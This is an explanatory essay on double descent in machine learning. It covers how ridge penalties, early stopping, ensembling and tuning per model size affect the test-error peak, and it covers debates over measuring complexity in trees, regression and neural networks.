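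In the worked example with signal strength r² = 1 and noise variance s² = 0.25, at n = p = 100, the best λ is 0.25. This penalty lowers the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.08 along a strong direction (d = 10) and from 10 to 0.004 along a weak one (d = 0.1). It therefore leaves the well-measured part of the fit nearly unchanged and almost removes the part that produced the peak.

Hastie and colleagues derived the best penalty and the resulting excess risk for large samples. The best λ is s²g/r², where g = p/n as before, and their formula simplifies to:

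excess risk = (r²/2g) × [ √((1 − g + λ)² + 4gλ) − (1 − g + λ) ]

| g = p/n | Best λ | Excess risk without penalty | Excess risk with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.275 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The peak is gone, and so is the second descent. With the best penalty, the risk simply rises with g.

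The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right to stop the risk from diverging at p = n. A λ ten times too large gives an excess risk of 0.63 there, and one ten times too small gives 0.75. Both are well above the 0.39 achieved with the best λ, but without a penalty the risk is infinite. Using the weaker penalty, 0.025, at every size leaves a low bump, with a risk of 0.75 at g = 1, 0.78 at g = 1.2 and 0.73 at g = 1.5. A weak penalty shared by all sizes may also explain why the peak remained in the 2019 CNNs.

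The best λ depends on the signal strength and the noise variance, which nobody knows in practice. Hastie and colleagues showed that, for large samples, λ can be chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a model fitted to all the others. The resulting risk is essentially the same as with the best λ.

Ridge regression removes the peak much as early stopping does, by preventing the model from fitting the training data exactly. At p = n in this example, the model with the best penalty has a mean squared training error of about 0.10. It never reaches the interpolation threshold, so we can't infer from it how models that do reach the threshold behave.

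### When a larger model is never worse

In 2020 Nakkiran, Venkat, Kakade and Ma proved that ridge regression with the best penalty has no peak in certain linear problems. They assumed normally distributed inputs with mean zero, whose components are independent and have equal variance, and a true answer that is linear in the inputs plus noise. For every sample size and model size, they chose the penalty λ that minimised expected test error. Under these conditions, adding a training example never increases the expected test error. *Moderating the ML Roller Coaster*, a news summary of the work, notes that earlier analyses described the limit of infinitely large models or datasets, while this proof covers every size.

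The second part of the theorem concerns model size. There, the problem stays fixed and each model receives the inputs through a random projection onto fewer dimensions, so a larger model captures more of the same signal. Each row of the table above is a new problem, so the rise in risk with the number of features does not contradict the theorem.

The setting in Belkin, Hsu and Xu, with 40 training examples and 100 features added in random order, fits the theorem's second part. Without a penalty, the expected test error was infinite around 40 features and 0.67 with all 100. With the best penalty at each size, the formula of Hastie and colleagues gives 0.98 with 20 features, 0.92 with 40, 0.81 with 70 and 0.66 with all 100, so the error now falls as features are added. Tuning greatly improves the medium-sized models but barely changes the largest, because it was already far from the threshold.

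Tuning does not make larger models better in every sequence. Suppose the unseen share of the signal shrinks quickly as the model gains features, as (1 + g)⁻². With r² = 1 and s² = 0.25, the tuned excess risk is 0.70 at g = 0.5, 0.66 at g = 1 and 0.72 at g = 2. The best size is now close to the interpolation threshold, where the unpenalised model is at its worst. Hastie and colleagues noticed this pattern and concluded that someone who tunes the penalty may want a model near the threshold.

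In their model of features as noisy readings of a few hidden variables, the tuned risk keeps falling as the number of features grows, which leads to the opposite advice. Far beyond the threshold, the best penalty approaches zero because the noise in the features acts much like a ridge penalty. A very large model of this kind therefore needs no deliberate regularisation, although one near the threshold still does.

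For neural networks, the 2020 paper has experiments but no proof. In simple convolutional networks, some penalty strengths removed double descent. *Moderating the ML Roller Coaster* reports that the researchers could find those strengths only by trial and error on the test set. This would be a serious flaw in a claim about how well a network performs, but it matters less here because choosing among a few penalties on a large test set lowers the measured error by much less than the height of a typical peak. The experiments show that a suitable penalty exists for these networks. They don't give engineers a rule for finding it, although a separate validation set could obviously replace the test set.

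### Averaging networks at the threshold

Early stopping and ridge regression both keep a model from fitting its training data exactly, but early stopping also shortens training and ridge regression also shrinks the weights, so neither can isolate the harm done by the exact fit. Ensembling can isolate that harm because every network still trains to the end.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained groups of five ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent label noise and combined each group's predictions by vote. Voting reduced test error most near the interpolation threshold. They took this as support for their view that networks at the threshold are very sensitive to noise, because a vote cancels many of the mistakes that the five networks do not share.

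The experiment overstates what voting can do in practice. Each of the five networks had its own random draw of wrong labels, so a given image had a 15 per cent chance of a wrong label in any one training set but less than a 3 per cent chance in three or more of the five. The vote therefore drew on much cleaner information than any single network had, whereas an engineer normally has only one set of labels. A second experiment, on CNNs without added noise, avoids this problem, and Nakkiran and colleagues regard it as consistent with the same explanation. Cheng and Spiegel's later ensemble results are also consistent with it.

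These results are more informative about the cause of the peak than those from early stopping. The extra error that voting removed must have been variance, as in the linear theory.

### Why error can fall twice during training

Epoch-wise double descent needs a separate explanation. Heckel and Yilmaz derived a formula for their account, in which parts of a model learn at different speeds. In linear regression with few features and many examples, the excess error after t steps is close to a sum with one term for each feature:

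A(1 − a)^(2t) + B[1 − (1 − a)^t]²

A is the signal the feature carries, a is the step size multiplied by the feature's variance, and B is the noise variance divided by the number of examples. The first part of the term is signal not yet learned, which shrinks with training, and the second is noise already fitted, which grows. Together they form a U-shaped curve that reaches its lowest point earlier in training when a is larger.

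Their two-feature example has A = 2.25 for both features, with a = 0.05 for the fast one and 0.001125 for the slow one. If we set B at 1.5, which is a lot of noise, the errors are:

| Step | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 2.15 | 3.06 |
| 70 | 1.42 | 1.93 | 3.35 |
| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Limit | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Total error rises between steps 20 and 70, then falls as the slow feature catches up. With long enough training, it rises again. With B = 0.5, the bump at step 70 disappears because the slow feature improves faster than the fast one deteriorates. This may be one reason epoch-wise double descent is much easier to find with noisy labels.

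Giving the slow feature a step size about 44 times larger makes both curves reach their lowest point at around step 18. This removes the bump and lowers the best total error from 2.40 to 1.80. Early stopping alone could not have achieved this, because with equal step sizes no single stopping point is best for both features.

Heckel and Yilmaz removed the epoch-wise peak in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 by reducing the step size of the layers that learned faster (the final layer of a CNN and the later half of ResNet18). This also reduced the CNN's lowest test error during training. They had no theory for these two networks, only an analogy with simpler ones, and they tested one dataset at one noise level.

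A smaller experiment tested the same idea without label noise, using a two-layer network trained on data from an exactly linear rule. Test error still fell, rose and fell again when both layers had the same step size, and a smaller step size for the second layer removed the peak. So different learning speeds can produce an epoch-wise peak without label noise, at least in a small network that can't match the rule exactly.

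The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained why some such account is needed. He accepted that the minimum-norm solution could explain double descent over model size and the amount of data, but did not see how it could explain improvement over training time. A network would first have to memorise the noise in a harmful way and then, with further training, switch to memorising it in a harmless way. Shah thought this implausible, though not impossible. He added that regularisation could not explain the improvement either, because it applies throughout training and does not begin at the threshold.

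The objection is correct for linear regression, because gradient descent started from zero moves steadily towards a single solution and never switches from one exact fit to another. Heckel and Yilmaz's explanation avoids this problem, because the later improvement comes from signal that the model learns late and does not require it to memorise the noise a second time.

In deep networks, something closer to what Shah doubted may happen. Kubo and colleagues' largest network recovered only after it had fitted most of the wrong labels. They argue that different learning speeds cannot explain good predictions from a network that fits noisy labels perfectly. That seems too strong, because a network can keep learning useful features from correctly labelled images after its training error is close to zero. They also found that a single very large activation appeared in an early layer and grew as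 the network's predictions recovered. But such an activation appeared in all three of their networks and only one recovered, so it can't be enough on its own to cause the recovery.

### Tuning each size separately

If the best penalty depends on model size, an experiment that uses the same penalty for every size favours some models over others. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in language models. The models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and their training made repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens (pieces of words) of web text.

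They first kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay as well, separately at each size, changing one setting at a time until no neighbouring value gave a lower loss on held-out text.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
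|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell at every increase in size. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. When the researchers tuned weight decay on the smallest model and used that value, 0.8, at every size, loss no longer fell steadily, even though they still tuned the learning rate and epochs at each size. When they instead reused the smallest model's 16 epochs, the benefit of size levelled off much sooner.

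Kim, Kotha and colleagues note that the steady fall in loss agrees with the theory of tuned ridge regression. This result is good evidence that using the same penalty at every model size can make large models look worse than they are. It is weaker evidence about double descent, because there was none for tuning to remove. With the customary weight decay, loss fell and then rose, with no second descent up to 1.4 billion parameters. The four model sizes, each roughly double the last, could also be too widely spaced to show a narrow peak.

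Their results on ensembles fit the variance explanation better. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size. Very large ensembles did best when each member was trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than a model used alone. Averaging already reduces variance, so each member can fit its training data more closely. The researchers suggest this training may also help because members learn different useful features. The right amount of regularisation therefore depends on whether a model will be used alone or in an ensemble, as well as on its size.

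### Is a peak that tuning removes still real?

Critics reasonably object that the standard double descent plot compares models of different sizes under one training protocol, which suits some sizes much better than others. Anyone choosing between two models would tune both. On this view, the medium-sized networks in the 2019 experiments look bad because nobody tuned the settings for their size, just as the 1.4-billion-parameter language model looked bad with too little weight decay.

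Defenders of double descent can argue that removing the peak by tuning does not show that the peak was an artefact. At each model size, a tuned curve takes the lowest error from many curves, one for each penalty or stopping time, so it can be smooth even when most of those curves have a peak. *Moderating the ML Roller Coaster* similarly warns that researchers can miss double descent if they report only their best-performing models.

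Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. In linear regression, regularisation removes the peak by limiting the division by small singular values that causes it, so its success supports the standard explanation. The peak is a real property of models with just enough parameters to fit noisy data exactly. The critics are right that it is a poor guide to choosing model size, because a competent engineer would tune such a model.

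It would be misleading to call the peak an artefact if only a carefully tuned penalty removed it. But early stopping is an ordinary precaution, and it removed the peak in most of the settings where Nakkiran and colleagues compare training with and without it. In the linear example, even a penalty ten times too weak removed most of the peak. However, Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks with SGD and with a fixed weight decay. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* counts SGD as implicit regularisation, but SGD did not prevent the peak in those experiments.

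Practitioners may not always use a penalty to prevent the peak. In their sea-temperature study, Klishin and colleagues saw a spike in error only when they used no penalty. Yet they report that engineers who build simplified models of physical systems commonly use exactly as many sensors as there are unknowns, which is the worst number to use without a penalty. The documentation of a popular sensor-placement software package even showed the resulting spike, but nobody in the field had discussed it as a phenomenon in its own right.

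## Does the second descent come from how parameters are counted in trees, boosting and linear regression?

Belkin and colleagues called double descent ubiquitous partly because they found it outside neural networks, in decision trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated those experiments and concluded that none contradicts the U-shaped curve. They argue that each plot's horizontal axis combines two different ways of adding parameters, and that test error starts to fall again exactly where the axis switches from one to the other.

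Their main experiments follow the original set-up and train on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. For each digit from 0 to 9, a separate model learns to output 1 for that digit and 0 for the rest. Test error is the squared error summed over the ten models. Measuring the share of misclassified digits instead gave curves of much the same shape.

### Trees and boosting

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some value, until it reaches a leaf. It then predicts the average label of the training examples in that leaf. More leaves allow a closer fit, but a tree stops splitting a leaf once all the examples in it have the same label, so on these data it stops growing before it has 10,000 leaves.

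Belkin and colleagues got past this limit by changing how they added parameters. They grew a single tree to full size, then added more full-size trees and averaged the predictions. The trees differ because each split is chosen from a random 28 of the 784 pixels. The horizontal axis shows only the total number of leaves, so the plot doesn't mark where they switched from growing one tree to adding more.

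Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves per tree and the number of trees separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error fell and then either rose or levelled off. When they fixed the number of leaves per tree and added trees, it fell and levelled off. The second descent appears only when the curve for one growing tree is joined to the curve for a growing number of trees.

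Starting to average while the single tree was still small moved the peak to the left, and starting early enough removed it. Test error fell once averaging began, even in models that never fitted their training data exactly. For trees, then, the second descent comes from averaging and doesn't require interpolation.

Boosting gave the same result. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees had ten leaves each, and a high learning rate of 0.85 made the model fit quickly. In the original experiment, Belkin and colleagues added boosting rounds until the squared training error was close to zero, then fixed the number of rounds and averaged several independently boosted models. Curth and colleagues found a U-shaped or L-shaped curve over rounds, and an L-shaped one over the number of models averaged.

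The argument is convincing for these two methods because the experimenters decided when to start averaging, and averaging reduces variance whenever it starts. Nakkiran and colleagues also reduced test error by combining the votes of five ResNets, but they didn't plot the result as one network with five times as many parameters. Cheng and Spiegel used the same two-stage axis in 2026 for trees trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, so the peak they report is open to the same objection.

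### Is there double descent in random forests?

A random forest averages many randomised trees, and two earlier papers objected to how Belkin and colleagues measured its size. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) calls the forest's double descent an artefact of how they defined capacity. It argues that adding trees is a form of regularisation, which lowers the error without changing the capacity of the underlying trees.

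Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, proposed replacing the total number of leaves with an average per tree. They reasoned from a standard learning-theory bound on the test error of a weighted average of classifiers. The bound depends on the weighted average of the classifiers' Rademacher complexities, so adding trees of the same complexity does not loosen it.

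They trained forests of 256 trees on five datasets with about 15,000 to 45,000 examples each, and raised the limit on leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. On four datasets, the forest's test error only fell. On the fifth, a dataset on adults' incomes, the forest overfit slightly. Single trees had a U-shaped test error curve on four datasets and didn't overfit on the other, but their error there was still much higher than the forest's.

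These results agree with the curves that Curth and colleagues obtained for a fixed number of trees. They don't contradict the measurements of Belkin and colleagues, because Buschjäger and Morik never switched from growing one tree to adding more. The claim in Buschjäger and Morik's title is about which axis to use.

Average tree size also cannot explain why forests work better than single trees. If the original experiment were plotted against leaves per tree, its whole second stage would be a vertical line, with error falling while complexity stayed the same. Using their own measure, Buschjäger and Morik estimated that forests were more complex than single trees on four of the five datasets, because the trees in the forests grew taller, yet the forests predicted better. They concluded that complexity in this sense does not predict a forest's performance.

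### Where minimum-norm regression changes course

Linear regression is a harder case for Curth and colleagues because Belkin and colleagues' experiment seems to have only one way of adding parameters. Belkin and colleagues used random Fourier features, each the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. They increased the number of features p past the number of examples n, and when many solutions fitted the data exactly, they took the one with the smallest norm.

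Curth and colleagues show that this solution contains a hidden second step. However many features there are, n training inputs span at most n directions. The minimum-norm fit makes exactly the same predictions as a procedure that first finds those directions without looking at the labels, then runs ordinary least squares with one coefficient for each. To see why, let X be the matrix of training inputs, with singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ, where D contains the n singular values. In the new directions, the training inputs become B = XV = UD, and a new input x becomes b = Vᵀx. The minimum-norm prediction is then:

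xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = bᵀBᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹y = bᵀB⁻¹y

B is an n × n matrix, so the last expression fits the data exactly with n coefficients. With 10,000 digits, going from 10,000 to 20,000 features therefore doubles the raw parameter count but leaves the number of fitted coefficients at 10,000.

The extra features still matter because they change the directions themselves. Curth and colleagues found that the small singular values grew substantially as they added features. This agrees with the usual explanation of the peak, in which an exact fit divides noise by singular values close to zero. Curth and colleagues describe the second descent as a model of fixed capacity fitted to an increasingly rich set of inputs.

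The two-step procedure is a special case of principal component regression. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the training inputs vary along them. The method usually keeps only the first few, so the number of components kept and the number of excess features (raw features minus components) can vary separately. Test error was U-shaped as the number of components increased with the excess fixed, and L-shaped as the excess increased with the number of components fixed. By changing which of the two they increased, the researchers moved the peak, removed it, or produced several peaks, some at more than n raw features.

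This experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one on trees. With the minimum-norm solution, each new feature adds a fitted coefficient only until p = n, so the change happens without the experimenter switching methods. Curth and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also conclude that the interpolation threshold itself does not cause the second descent. For this method, the effect of the threshold cannot be separated from the effect of the change, because the number of fitted coefficients stops growing exactly when the model can fit any set of labels.

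Moving the switch also changes the method. A model that keeps 3,000 of 10,000 possible components drops the directions in which the inputs vary least, and these make an exact fit unstable. An early switch therefore removes the peak for much the same reason as a ridge penalty, so the result doesn't show that the peak in the unregularised method was an artefact of counting.

### Principal component regression without a peak

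*No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön, 2024), which studies the method in its own right, supports this reading. The paper analyses data that vary strongly in a few directions and equally in all others. It proves results for the risk in high dimensions, and finds that principal component regression regularises the model and prevents the peak at the interpolation threshold.

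The title is broader than the result, because the peak's absence depends on how many components the method keeps. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) finds that the risk shows double descent when the method keeps a large fixed share of the components, and that keeping a smaller share weakens or removes the peak. It also finds that ridge regression with the best penalty always does better than principal component regression when all directions of the input have equal variance.

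The source of the components also matters. *On the number of variables to use in principal component regression* (2019) studied an "oracle" version that computes its components from the true covariance of the inputs, which is normally unknown, and found double descent with a spike at p = n. The training sample can still have a singular value close to zero when the components come from the true covariance. If they come from the sample instead, the method can leave out the direction with that singular value.

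The 2019 analysis also found that the lowest risk could lie on either side of the spike. When the variance of successive components decayed slowly or not at all, some model past the threshold had lower risk than every model before it. When the variance decayed faster, this happened only without noise.

### The effective number of parameters

Identifying two axes by hand is possible for a tree, but doing so for every new method would be difficult. Curth and colleagues therefore proposed a single measure of complexity to replace the raw parameter count. It applies to smoothers, methods whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. These include linear regression, trees, forests and boosted trees.

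Let w(x) be the list of n weights that a fitted model gives to the training labels when it predicts at input x. For m evaluation inputs x₁ to xₘ, the effective number of parameters is:

(n/m) × [ ‖w(x₁)‖² + … + ‖w(xₘ)‖² ]

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. It is larger when a prediction relies heavily on a few labels than when it spreads the weight over many.

A simple way to check the measure is to apply it to the k-nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to the input. Each of those k labels has a weight of 1/k, and all other labels have a weight of zero. The squared weights add up to k × (1/k²) = 1/k, so with n training examples the effective number of parameters is n/k. With 10,000 examples, that is 10,000 for one neighbour, 100 for a hundred neighbours, and 1 for an average of all the labels. In ordinary least squares with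 fewer features than examples, the measure equals exactly p, the number of features, on the training inputs, as a parameter count should.

The older measure of a model's effective number of parameters used only training inputs. Curth and colleagues extended it to new inputs, which is essential past the interpolation threshold, where models can fit the training labels exactly. A linear smoother that can fit any labels exactly must, at each training input, give that input's own label a weight of one and every other label a weight of zero. The squared weights then add up to one at each of the n training inputs, so the older measure equals n however many raw parameters the model has. At a new input, the weight need not fall on a single label, and different exact fits can spread it very differently.

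Suppose every leaf of a tree contains a single training example. The tree then gives all the weight to one label, so its effective number of parameters is n on both training and new inputs. If we average 100 such trees, they may use 100 different examples at a new input, each with a weight of 0.01, and the effective number drops to n/100. At a training input, every tree uses that input's own label, so the number stays at n. In the MNIST trees, leaves often held several digits with the same label, so the training value was not exactly n. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) uses the measure to describe a forest by the number of nearest neighbours it effectively averages.

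A similar calculation works for the earlier example of linear regression with 100 training examples. In large samples, the effective number on new inputs is n × g/(1 − g) below the threshold and n/(g − 1) above it, with g = p/n as before.

| Features p | Effective number, training inputs | Effective number, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
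| 90 | 90 | 900 | 2.25 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.59 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 0.93 |

The number on new inputs can exceed n because regression weights can be negative or larger than one, unlike the weights in an average. The number is very large near the threshold and falls quickly past it.

### Why textbooks had no second descent

Much of classical statistics studied in-sample error, which compares a model's predictions at the original training inputs with newly drawn labels. This error cannot fall again once models are large enough to fit the training data exactly, because all such models make the same predictions at those inputs.

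*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) illustrated this with linear regression on 100 examples, where only the first 50 features affected the labels. Error on new inputs showed double descent. In-sample error followed the usual U-shaped curve below the threshold and was flat above it, at twice the noise variance, because the old and new labels each contribute noise.

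Curth also questions whether a U-shaped curve always reflects a trade-off between bias and variance. The evidence comes from nearest-neighbour models fitted to 100 noisy examples of a curved function. At the training inputs, using fewer neighbours always reduced bias and increased variance. On new inputs, going from ten neighbours down to one increased both, because the closest example can still be some distance away. Test error was U-shaped even without noise.

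This helps explain why smoother predictions can be better in every respect, as they may be in a large forest. It also makes the 2023 conclusion seem less necessary. If the textbook trade-off is about in-sample error, double descent on new inputs never contradicted it, as Curth acknowledges, so no new axis was needed to reconcile the two.

### Does the new axis restore a single U?

Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters, measured on new inputs, for models trained to separate zeros from all other digits. In all three methods, the effective number stopped increasing once the way of adding parameters changed. The models that had formed the second descent now lay further to the left, and the curves became U-shaped. Adding trees or excess features lowered the curves, shifted them to the left and made their right-hand ends rise less steeply.

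The plots therefore contain a separate U-shaped curve for each number of trees or excess features. Two models on different curves can have the same effective number and very different errors. In the table above, the models with 10 and 1,000 features both have an effective number of 11, but their excess risks are 0.03 and 0.93. The models with 50 and 200 features also share an effective number but differ in excess risk. When excess risk is plotted against the effective number, the models below the threshold lie on a straight line, and the others form a U above it.

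The gap can also go the other way. In an example by Belkin, Hsu and Xu with 40 training examples and 100 features, a model that uses 16 of the features has 28 effective parameters, and the model that uses all 100 has 27. If the features enter in random order, their formula gives an expected test error of 1.49 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one. If the most important features enter first, the small model's expected error is 0.12. The small model has the same effective number of parameters in both cases because that number depends on the inputs and the fitting method, not on how much of the signal the chosen features carry.

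What the measure does capture is variance. If the weights are fixed and every label has independent noise of variance s², the variance of a prediction at x is s²‖w(x)‖². Averaged over new inputs, expected test error is therefore:

s² + average squared bias + s² × (effective number)/n

Plotting test error against the effective number of parameters thus means plotting it against one of its own components. Some of the rise on the right of the U is guaranteed, because error must increase with the effective number of parameters unless bias falls fast enough to compensate. A peak caused by variance will tend to move to the right-hand end of this axis, whatever produced it.

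The formula is only approximate for trees and boosting, because the labels also determine how the trees split and so affect the weights. Curth and colleagues note this and say they want to measure the amount of smoothing, not estimate variance. Their digit data also have no added noise, and what the models cannot express may not behave like independent noise of equal variance.

The argument is only partly circular. The effective number can be calculated without test labels, and bias could have prevented the U shapes but did not. The measure would be more persuasive if it could predict which of several models will do best, and Curth and colleagues tested this with boosting. They combined six limits on tree size with seven learning rates, and kept the combinations whose squared training error fell below 0.0001 within 500 rounds. Among these models, a low effective number on test inputs could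 help identify one with low test error. They call the evidence anecdotal, and the rule cannot hold in general, because the model with 1,000 features in the table has a far lower effective number than the one with 200 but a higher risk.

### A rival definition

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, object that the measure of Curth and colleagues covers variance alone and applies only to smoothers. Their own measure is called random-X degrees of freedom and works for any prediction method. It compares a model with ordinary least squares on ideal data, where the true answer is linear in the features, and asks how many features d would give least squares the same gap between test and training error. The answer is the value of d that solves:

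(test error − training error)/s² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

Since the right-hand side goes to infinity as d approaches n − 1, the measure never exceeds n − 1. The "emergent" version uses the real labels, so bias counts towards complexity. The "intrinsic" version trains and tests the same method on pure noise, so it measures only how readily the method overfits.

Patil and colleagues also repeated the experiment that grows one tree until it fits the data and then adds more trees. They used 2,000 simulated examples with 50 features and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. Test error showed double descent. Once the tree fitted the data, the classical measure of model complexity, calculated on training inputs, stayed constant, while both new measures fell. This agrees with the finding of Curth and colleagues, who used different data and a different definition.

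The emergent version, however, is more seriously circular than the measure it is meant to improve on. When training error is zero, the left-hand side of the equation is test error divided by the noise variance. Emergent complexity is then a rescaled test error, so ordering models that fit their data exactly by complexity also orders them by test error. In the worked example, the models with 110, 200 and 1,000 features have emergent values of about 91, 76 and 80, in the same order as their risks. A curve of test error against emergent complexity therefore cannot show a second descent among such models, whatever the data.

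The intrinsic version avoids this problem but is closely related to the 2023 measure. For linear smoothers that fit their data exactly, the left-hand side becomes one plus the ratio of Curth and colleagues' effective number of parameters to n. Both measures therefore rank such models in the same order, although the values differ a great deal. The model with 1,000 features has an effective number of 11 and an intrinsic value of about 41. A model with 50 features has an intrinsic value of 50 and a much lower risk, so plotting risk against the intrinsic value doesn't produce a single U in the worked example either.

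A lower value does not identify the better method either. On simulated data that favoured ridge regression, Patil and colleagues found that ridge with a well-chosen penalty predicted best but had a much higher emergent complexity than a well-tuned nearest-neighbour model. Several reasonable definitions of complexity give different values, so none is obviously the right one.

### The limit to methods other than deep learning

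Curth and colleagues restricted their claim to methods other than deep learning. They left open whether neural networks also combine two ways of adding parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* cites their work for the broader point that a parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models, but their 2023 experiments included no neural networks.

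The argument about trees does not apply directly to the large 2019 experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues, who changed only the width within each sweep, so nothing else changed at the threshold. The argument fits the earlier digit networks of Belkin and colleagues better, because they did change the training rules at the threshold.

Minimum-norm regression is a more plausible guide to deep networks than trees or boosting. Its fitting procedure itself causes the change, and an experimenter who just keeps adding parameters would not notice it. If gradient descent similarly leads larger networks to smoother fits, their effective number of parameters on new inputs should also fall past the interpolation threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends this measure to neural networks.

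## Do other measures of complexity remove the peak in neural networks?

The effective number of parameters is calculated from the weight each training label has in a model's predictions. Linear regression and trees give these weights directly, but neural networks don't, because the labels affect a network's output through thousands of training steps. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar approximate the weights by following the network through those steps.

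### A network as a weighted sum of labels

Each training step changes the network's parameters a little. If the step is small enough, the change in a prediction is close to the gradient of that prediction (its rate of change with respect to each parameter) multiplied by the change in the parameters. Adding these changes to the network's starting prediction gives the telescoping model:

f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) + sum over steps t of ∇f_{t−1}(x) · (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

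Here f_t(x) is the prediction at input x after t steps, θ_t is the list of parameters at that step, and ∇f is the gradient.

With squared loss, the labels enter this sum in a simple way. A training example with input x_i and label y_i, in a batch of b examples at learning rate a, moves the prediction at x by:

(a/b) × [∇f(x) · ∇f(x_i)] × (y_i − f(x_i))

The factor in square brackets is large when the same changes in the parameters affect both inputs. Suppose it equals 2, a/b is 0.1, the label is 1 and the network currently predicts 0.3 for the training example. The prediction at x then rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The label contributes 0.2 × y_i to this change, and the rest depends on f(x_i). But f(x_i) is itself a sum of earlier changes of the same kind, so it too is a weighted sum of labels plus a constant. Working through all the steps gives:

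f_T(x) ≈ w_1(x) y_1 + … + w_n(x) y_n + c(x)

The constant c(x) comes from the network's random starting predictions. The weights w go into the same formula as before.

In linear regression, the approximation is exact and long training from zero gives the weights of the minimum-norm solution, so the new measure agrees with the old one there. In a network, the labels affect the gradients during training, so different labels would produce different weights, as they do in trees. The measure also leaves out c(x), so it misses some of the variation between networks that start from different random weights.

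### Cats, dogs and two effective numbers

Jeffares and colleagues repeated an experiment by Belkin and colleagues on telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They converted 1,000 training photographs to greyscale, shrank them to 8 × 8 pixels, and trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using squared loss and SGD with momentum. They tried 22 widths from 1 to 5,000 hidden units, with four random seeds.

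Test error showed double descent. The effective number of parameters rose steadily with width on the training inputs, but on the test inputs it fell once the networks were past the interpolation threshold. By this measure, the widest networks make smoother predictions on new images than networks that only just fit the data, even though they have far more parameters. Minimum-norm regression behaves similarly, except that its effective number of parameters on the training inputs stays at n, the number of training examples, past the threshold.

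The stopping rule could explain part of the fall in the effective number on test inputs. Training ended when a network classified every training image correctly, when its training loss had almost stopped improving, or after 30,000 epochs. Networks past the threshold stopped for the first reason, possibly well before they matched the labels exactly, while the narrow ones could stop only for the other two. Stopping sooner usually keeps the weights on the labels smaller, which lowers the effective number. But it should also have lowered the effective number on training inputs, which kept rising, so it is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

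The measure also responds to differences in training that a parameter count cannot show. Jeffares and colleagues trained a network whose starting weights were six times their usual size to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart. It took about 100,000 steps to predict new digits well, long after it had fitted the training data. This delay is known as grokking. With ordinary starting weights, the same architecture needed about 100 steps and used substantially fewer effective parameters.

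Networks with one hidden layer and ordinary starting weights, trained on the same digits, had no peak in test error at any width until the researchers mislabelled 20 per cent of the training examples. This fits the earlier evidence that easy, clean data often produce no peak.

The method requires squared loss and small training steps. With cross-entropy, the more usual loss, each step is not a linear function of the labels. For the grokking experiment, the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth of its original value to keep the approximation accurate, and the grokking became less pronounced. A lower learning rate may also lead to a different solution, as it seemed to in the 5,000-unit digit network of Kim, Sun and Liang. The method also requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step. Even with these tiny images, one seed across all the widths took 36 hours on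 average, so nobody could apply the method unchanged to the large networks in which double descent matters most.

### Counting the directions that the data determine

In 2020, Maddox and colleagues proposed a different measure of complexity for networks, based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. A large eigenvalue means a small move in that direction raises the loss sharply, so the data determine the parameters quite precisely along it. An eigenvalue near zero means the parameters can move a long way in that direction with little effect on the loss.

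With eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_k and a positive constant z, the effective dimensionality is:

λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + … + λ_k/(λ_k + z)

Each eigenvalue much larger than z adds almost 1 to the sum, and each eigenvalue much smaller than z adds almost nothing. For example, when z = 1, a five-parameter model with eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.01 and 0 has an effective dimensionality of about 2.4. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics, where it counts the directions in which the data have narrowed the range of plausible parameters.

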